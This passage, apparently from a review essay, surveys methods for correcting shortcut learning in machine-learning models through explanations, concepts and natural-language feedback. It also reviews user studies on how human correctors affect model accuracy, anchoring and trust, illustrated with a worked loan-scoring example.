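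The method worked less well for the network trained on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network still relied to some extent on the agar in the background. They suggest that the colour images contain too little information about the disease for the network to work without using the agar.

### Has the shortcut gone, or only its trace?

A penalty reduces what one explanation method shows. The shortcut might survive in a form that this method doesn't detect. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested for this by correcting models with one method and inspecting them with others. They scored how strongly each explanation highlighted the shortcut, on decoy digits like those of Ross and colleagues and on skin images in which coloured patches go with the diagnosis.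 These are the scores for the input-gradient penalty:

| Explanation used to inspect the model | Digits, before | Digits, after | Skin images, before | Skin images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, which the penalty targets | 23.1% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |

Input gradients alone would suggest that the digits model had stopped using the shortcut, but LIME still highlighted it. LIME was probably misleading in this case. Test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares, which would be unlikely if the model still relied on the shortcut.

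The results on the skin images are more worrying, because none of the six correction methods compared improved accuracy and there was no version of the data without patches to use as a baseline. LIME's score hardly changed, so the model may well have kept much of its reliance on the patches. Testing the model by changing the suspected input, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the background, is safer than trusting a cleaner explanation.

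In the loan formula, the postcode has only one weight, so any shortcut based on the postcode must use that weight. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that five different attribution penalties lead to the same best model in the linear case. It also shows how this result no longer holds in a neural network when the penalty applies to an internal representation. With a common type of network layer, a gradient penalty changes how the later layers use the representation but doesn't change the earlier layers that produce it. A penalty on the gradient multiplied by the input does change those earlier layers.

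A model may also swap one shortcut for another. Suppose the bank's records include the branch where each person applied, and the branch matches the postcode exactly. Training then gives the missed payment, the postcode and the branch weights of about −0.33 each. If a strong penalty reduces the postcode's weight to zero, the other two weights change to −0.5. The applicant from that postcode who has an income of 26 and a clean record now scores −0.2 instead of −0.37. The bank still refuses her because of where she lives, but the explanation no longer mentions her postcode.

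*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which improves on the gradient penalty and reports better results on every dataset it tested, acknowledges this risk. It argues that the main problem is identifying all the shortcuts beforehand. That is true of the branch example, but identifying them all is a lot to ask of the user. Repeating the loop can help her find more of them. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches, the new explanations led them to notice dark corners in the skin images, a possible shortcut they had not known about.

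### Correcting examples and concepts

Marking pixels is tedious, so researchers have recently looked for easier ways to correct a model. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, the system changes an image until the model's prediction flips, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the model was relying on a shortcut, and the changed image becomes a training example. For the loan model, the system might move a refused applicant out of the postcode and find that the model now approves her. The officer would only have to say that she should still be refused.

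*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) tests this method with a simple screen on which a person accepts or discards each image, though most of its experiments use a second network as the teacher. It also includes a teacher that answers at random, to check that any improvement comes from the answers rather than just from having more images. This check is useful because when Friedrich and colleagues gave one older method arbitrary markings on the decoy digits, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points with correct markings.

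Other systems let people correct concepts, which are features that people can name. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these concepts, then uses only them to make its final prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a skin model that wrongly detects dots on unmarked skin. The user switches "dots" off and the model recalculates. This is much easier than marking pixels, but it usually corrects only the current case. It is more like a what-if query than teaching, since the model may detect the same false dots in the next patient.

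*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a text caption in place of a list of concepts. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the added concept was the one most typical of the correct class, so choosing it required already knowing that class. The result shows that the model responds to corrections, but it doesn't show that a user who is unsure of the diagnosis could supply them.

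Giving a model correct information can make its predictions worse. In *SL-CBM* (2026), replacing predicted concepts with their true values helped only one of three models and reduced the accuracy of the other two. *SL-CBM* attributes this to those two models not having learned the concepts faithfully. For example, if a model's "dots" feature responds to hair, switching it off when there are no dots removes information about hair that the final prediction was using.

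### Larger models and corrections in words

Large language models have billions of internal values, few of which mean anything to a person. SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. A person then inspects the features behind a classifier's predictions and removes the irrelevant ones.

The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and was trained on data in which profession and gender were correlated. They judged 55 features irrelevant, such as ones that promoted female-associated language. Removing them almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as removing features selected using data in which gender and profession were not correlated. A user facing an unknown shortcut would not have such data.

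Follow-up work has tended to automate the judging of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and used a language model to decide which features were interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a related approach on image models, including one that associated graffiti with freight cars. These methods remove features from a trained model, so they avoid retraining it.

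Many users would rather just say what is wrong. Language models can take such feedback directly, but a single message may call for several changes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts before updating the model. Suppose the officer writes, "Don't count her postcode. For students, mention the guarantor as well. This is getting annoying." The first sentence is a fix that any valid answer needs, the second applies only to students, and the third gives the model nothing to learn. A system that treated all three alike might start mentioning guarantors to everyone, not only students.

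Getting a model to act on good feedback is a separate problem. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7, did not fully incorporate external feedback, and that various sampling strategies helped only modestly. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a student model to use hints from a teacher model that can see the solution. This kind of feedback mostly concerns wrong answers, but the loan officer needs to correct a bad reason for a right answer. A language model may also stop mentioning the postcode while still using it, so a change in its stated reasons does not prove that the correction worked.

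### The perfect corrector

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which the corrector made no mistakes. Teso and Kersting simulated a user who marked every irrelevant part and nothing else. In the plant study, the biologist gave one rule, and software applied it to every image. *Chat-CBM* (2025) lets users correct concepts in conversation, but in its automated tests on datasets without concept labels, a language model that had been given the right answer made the corrections.

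Incomplete corrections do little damage with some methods. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only part of each decoy square, the gradient penalty improved accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete markings. Counterexamples improved accuracy by only 6.7 points with partial markings, compared with 20 for complete ones, because the unmarked part of the square stayed in every copy and still revealed the digit. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images, considerably fewer than counterexamples did. An officer with little time would therefore do better with the penalty, if the bank's model has usable gradients.

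Arbitrary markings are a harsher test. They changed accuracy by only 3.3 points under the gradient penalty, but lowered it by 22.1 points under a variant based on second-order derivatives. For simpler settings, *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes algorithms with a proven limit on the number of mistakes, which depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules.

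However, people's errors are unlikely to be arbitrary. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) notes that research has mostly neglected how human biases affect the correction loop. Suppose the loan officer believes the postcode is a fair guide to risk and missed payments are usually clerical errors, so she marks the missed payment as irrelevant. The same penalty that repaired the model now gives −0.1 to the missed payment and −0.9 to the postcode. The corrected model still fits every past record, so the bank's accuracy tests would not reveal her mistake.

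## What happens when real people correct explanations

A loan officer correcting a model may mark the wrong inputs, lose patience or come to think less of the model as she works, whereas a simulated corrector always marks the right inputs. In several studies, real people have corrected a model, but they were mostly lay people doing easy tasks such as sorting emails about sport. Some studies measured how much the model improved, and others measured what people understood or how much they trusted the model.

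### Correcting the words a classifier uses

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. It shows how much each word counted towards a prediction. A separate chart lists every word the classifier uses, and users can add or delete words, or drag a bar to change a word's weight. Arrows show which predictions have become more or less confident, and an undo button reverses any change to the words.

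The 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, spent 30 minutes making the predictions as accurate as they could. Forty used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only put messages in the right folder. The classifier started with ten labelled messages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if it finds most of a folder's messages and adds few wrong ones.

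| | Labels only | Explanations and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| F1 score at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |
| Understanding of the classifier (of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each action improved the classifier about twice as much with the full program. However, EluciDebug limited its list of words so that people could follow it, which held back the group that only labelled messages. When the researchers later trained classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, that group's labels gave an F1 score of 0.94 and the other group's gave 0.87. This second comparison shows that half an hour of plain labelling can produce a very good classifier when examples are plentiful, but it left out the word corrections, so it doesn't show what they would add to a larger vocabulary. A bank has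 more reason to want corrections because it may wait years for each example, until it learns whether the borrower repays.

The gain in understanding is less certain than it looks. Most of it came from questions about words that affected the classifier but had no obvious link to the topic. During this test, only the group with explanations had a chart of the classifier's important words, so some participants in that group may have read the answers off it. The study also can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from that of correcting them, because one group did both and the other did neither.

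Correcting individual words works for a classifier that counts words, but a neural network forms internal features that have no names. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) made a word cloud for each of the 30 features in a small text classifier, using the phrases that activated it most. Crowd workers judged which class each cloud fitted, if any. When their answer conflicted with how the network used a feature, the researchers could switch that feature off and retrain the last layer. They report that this improved classifiers trained on biased data or tested on texts unlike their training data. SHIFT, the later method for language models, removes features in much the same way.

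Ten workers judged each word cloud. If each worker is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least six of the ten will be right about 85% of the time. An officer who corrects a model alone has no one to outvote their mistakes. Even a panel gives little protection if its members share a false belief, for instance that a postcode is a fair guide to risk.

### When people know more than the model

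Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, also used hockey and baseball emails. They recruited 180 people for an experiment with a weak model, trained on 16 emails, and another 180 for one with a strong model, trained on 200. Each person reviewed 20 predictions. A third of them corrected or confirmed the label, a third named the three words that should decide each email, and a third gave the model no feedback. Half of the people in each group saw the three words that had most influenced the model. The researchers applied the corrections only after the session, with these results:

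| | Accuracy before | After label corrections | After word corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

With just 20 emails, word corrections closed more than half the gap between the weak model and the strong one. The strong model gained little because it had already learned most of what a sports fan's corrections could add. A loan officer's corrections should likewise help most where the bank has few records, such as for a new type of customer.

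Seeing the model's explanations did not lead to better corrections. Accuracy after the update differed by less than 0.2 points between people who saw them and people who did not. But people can name hockey words without knowing which words the model uses, whereas the officer could object to the postcode only if an explanation or some other test had shown her that the model relied on it.

### Anchoring and extra work

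Explanations may also pull people's corrections towards the model's top words. With the weak model, 28% of the words people supplied matched its top words when people had seen them, compared with 21% when they had not. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%. Some of this overlap is harmless, because many of the strong model's top words were good ones.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai and colleagues (2020) studied explanations during active learning, in which the system selects the cases whose labels should improve the model most. Explanations helped people calibrate their trust and give richer feedback, but also made them anchor on the model's judgement and increased their mental workload. The effects depended on people's knowledge of the task, experience with AI and enjoyment of demanding thought.

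Anchoring matters because it removes the labels the model would learn most from. Suppose the officer labels 100 past applications while seeing the model's guesses, 40 of which are wrong. If she ignored the guesses and was right 80% of the time, she would correct 32 of the 40 errors. If she instead accepted one guess in four without thinking, she would correct only 24. The model would then train on the mistakes she missed as if she had confirmed them.

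Kulesza and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable difference in workload. But their comparison group labelled almost four times as many messages, and one member remarked, "That was a long 30 minutes." Explanations probably add effort to each case, but they may reduce total effort if people then need fewer cases.

### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

In the experiment with the weak model, Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would feel frustrated if they had to use it for sorting their boss's emails. These are the shares who agreed at least slightly:

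| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

With the poor model, people who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. Explanations raised frustration at least as much among people who could give feedback, and the analysis found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback. Explanations exposed the model's flaws, which annoyed people whether or not they could respond. Being able to give feedback separately reduced frustration. Trust followed the same pattern. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration, but people who had to supply words without seeing the model's words trusted it less than people who supplied no words and saw no explanation.

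*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports that giving feedback lowered trust. The 153 participants checked 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around faces. Some had to fix every wrong box and believed the system was learning from their corrections. The others only said whether each result was right. There was no model, and the researchers had decided in advance whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same. People who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. The researchers suspect that people remembered the errors better after fixing them.

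The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they asked people to do quite different things:

| Study | What people corrected | Did they see reasons? | Did their corrections change the system as they worked? | Effect of correcting on their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Words and labels | Yes | Yes | Rated the program more helpful than labelling alone |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Words or labels | Half of them | No | Less frustration, more trust |
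| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Boxes around faces | No | No, but they believed so | Less trust, lower estimates of accuracy |

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) propose that results differ between studies because redrawing boxes is a chore with one right answer, whereas choosing important words lets people put their own understanding into the model. They repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data, and then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Editing the classifier's five most important words had no detectable effect on trust or on estimates of its accuracy.

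This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the face task, yet neither effect was significant in the new analysis. People who fixed boxes gave a worse rating only for how the system had changed over time. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no detectable difference. Unlike the face task, the text experiments showed reasons, and the paper acknowledges that these explanations may have prevented the loss of trust.

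### Seeing what a correction did

People are poor judges of whether a model has learned anything. In both text experiments, participants thought the classifier became more accurate from round to round, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. Even people who gave it no feedback, and had no reason to expect a change, thought it improved. In the weak-model experiment, 53% of those who gave no feedback expected the model to correct an earlier mistake by itself.

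A system should therefore show what each correction changed, as EluciDebug does with its arrows. But a bad correction can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. If the officer wrongly marked the missed payment as irrelevant, a list of changed past decisions would be empty and would not help her. A preview on new cases would reveal more. The applicant from the postcode with an income of 26, a debt of 14 and a clean record would now score −0.6. The applicant from outside it with an income of 30, the same debt and a missed payment would score 0.6. The officer would see that her correction penalises the reliable payer and rewards the applicant who missed a payment.

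*EXMOS* (2024) describes a system in which healthcare experts steer a prediction model by changing its training data, using manual and automated settings. These settings encouraged users to explore and helped them understand the model, but the study was designed to compare explanations, and it calls for research that tests the settings separately. It recommends offering both manual and automated settings because users wanted different amounts of control. For the bank, fixing a wrongly recorded missed payment in the data would be safer than telling the model to ignore missed payments.

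Someone also has to be responsible for a bad correction. In the email and photograph studies, the worst outcome was a message in the wrong folder or a misplaced box, but a loan officer's correction could make a model refuse hundreds of applicants she never meets. An undo button helps only if someone notices the harm, so a bank should record who made each correction and have a second person approve it. *EXMOS* suggests that data settings could help healthcare experts, medical researchers and developers work together, which would make such a review easier.

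### People compared with simulated correctors

Simulated corrections produced much larger gains in some tests. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues raised accuracy on the decoy digits by about 41 points, while people's word corrections raised the weak email model's accuracy by 9.7 points. This difference doesn't show that people are worse at correcting models, because the penalty had a planted shortcut to remove and the email model had too few examples.

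The number of corrections need not be an obstacle. Users of EluciDebug changed 61 words in half an hour, and Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images. It is harder to say how often people would mark the right thing. Participants in the email studies knew the subject well. Only 1% of the labels they gave Smith-Renner and colleagues were wrong, and they were unsure about another 8%. It is much harder to decide whether a postcode is a legitimate reason for a refusal. A direct comparison would give people and a simulated corrector the same model, hidden shortcut and number of corrections, then test both results on data without the shortcut. *FIND* comes closest because its workers dealt with biased data, but it relied on the combined judgement of a panel.

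### Whether correctors judge advice better

None of these studies measured whether correcting a model makes people better at telling its good advice from its bad. The EluciDebug study tested whether participants could say why the classifier would make a given prediction, which is close to simulatability. The others collected participants' trust ratings and estimates of overall accuracy, but someone can know that a system is right 80% of the time without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

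Correcting explanations could plausibly help people, because it makes them look closely at errors. But it also changes the model, so what they learn can go out of date. Suppose the officer discovers that the model with the postcode shortcut gives applicants with clean records from that postcode scores that are half a point too low, and she learns to allow for this. Her correction then reduces the error to 0.1. An applicant from the postcode with an income of 21, a debt of 14 and no missed payments now scores −0.3. Without any error, the score would be −0.2, which is still a refusal. If the officer adds half a point out of habit, she gets 0.2 and wrongly approves the loan.

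To measure how correcting a model affects people's judgement, researchers could pair each corrector with someone who receives the same corrected model without having worked on it. Both would decide new cases before and after seeing the model's advice. If the correctors had a higher sum of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), they would have learned something from correcting the model beyond what the better model provides.
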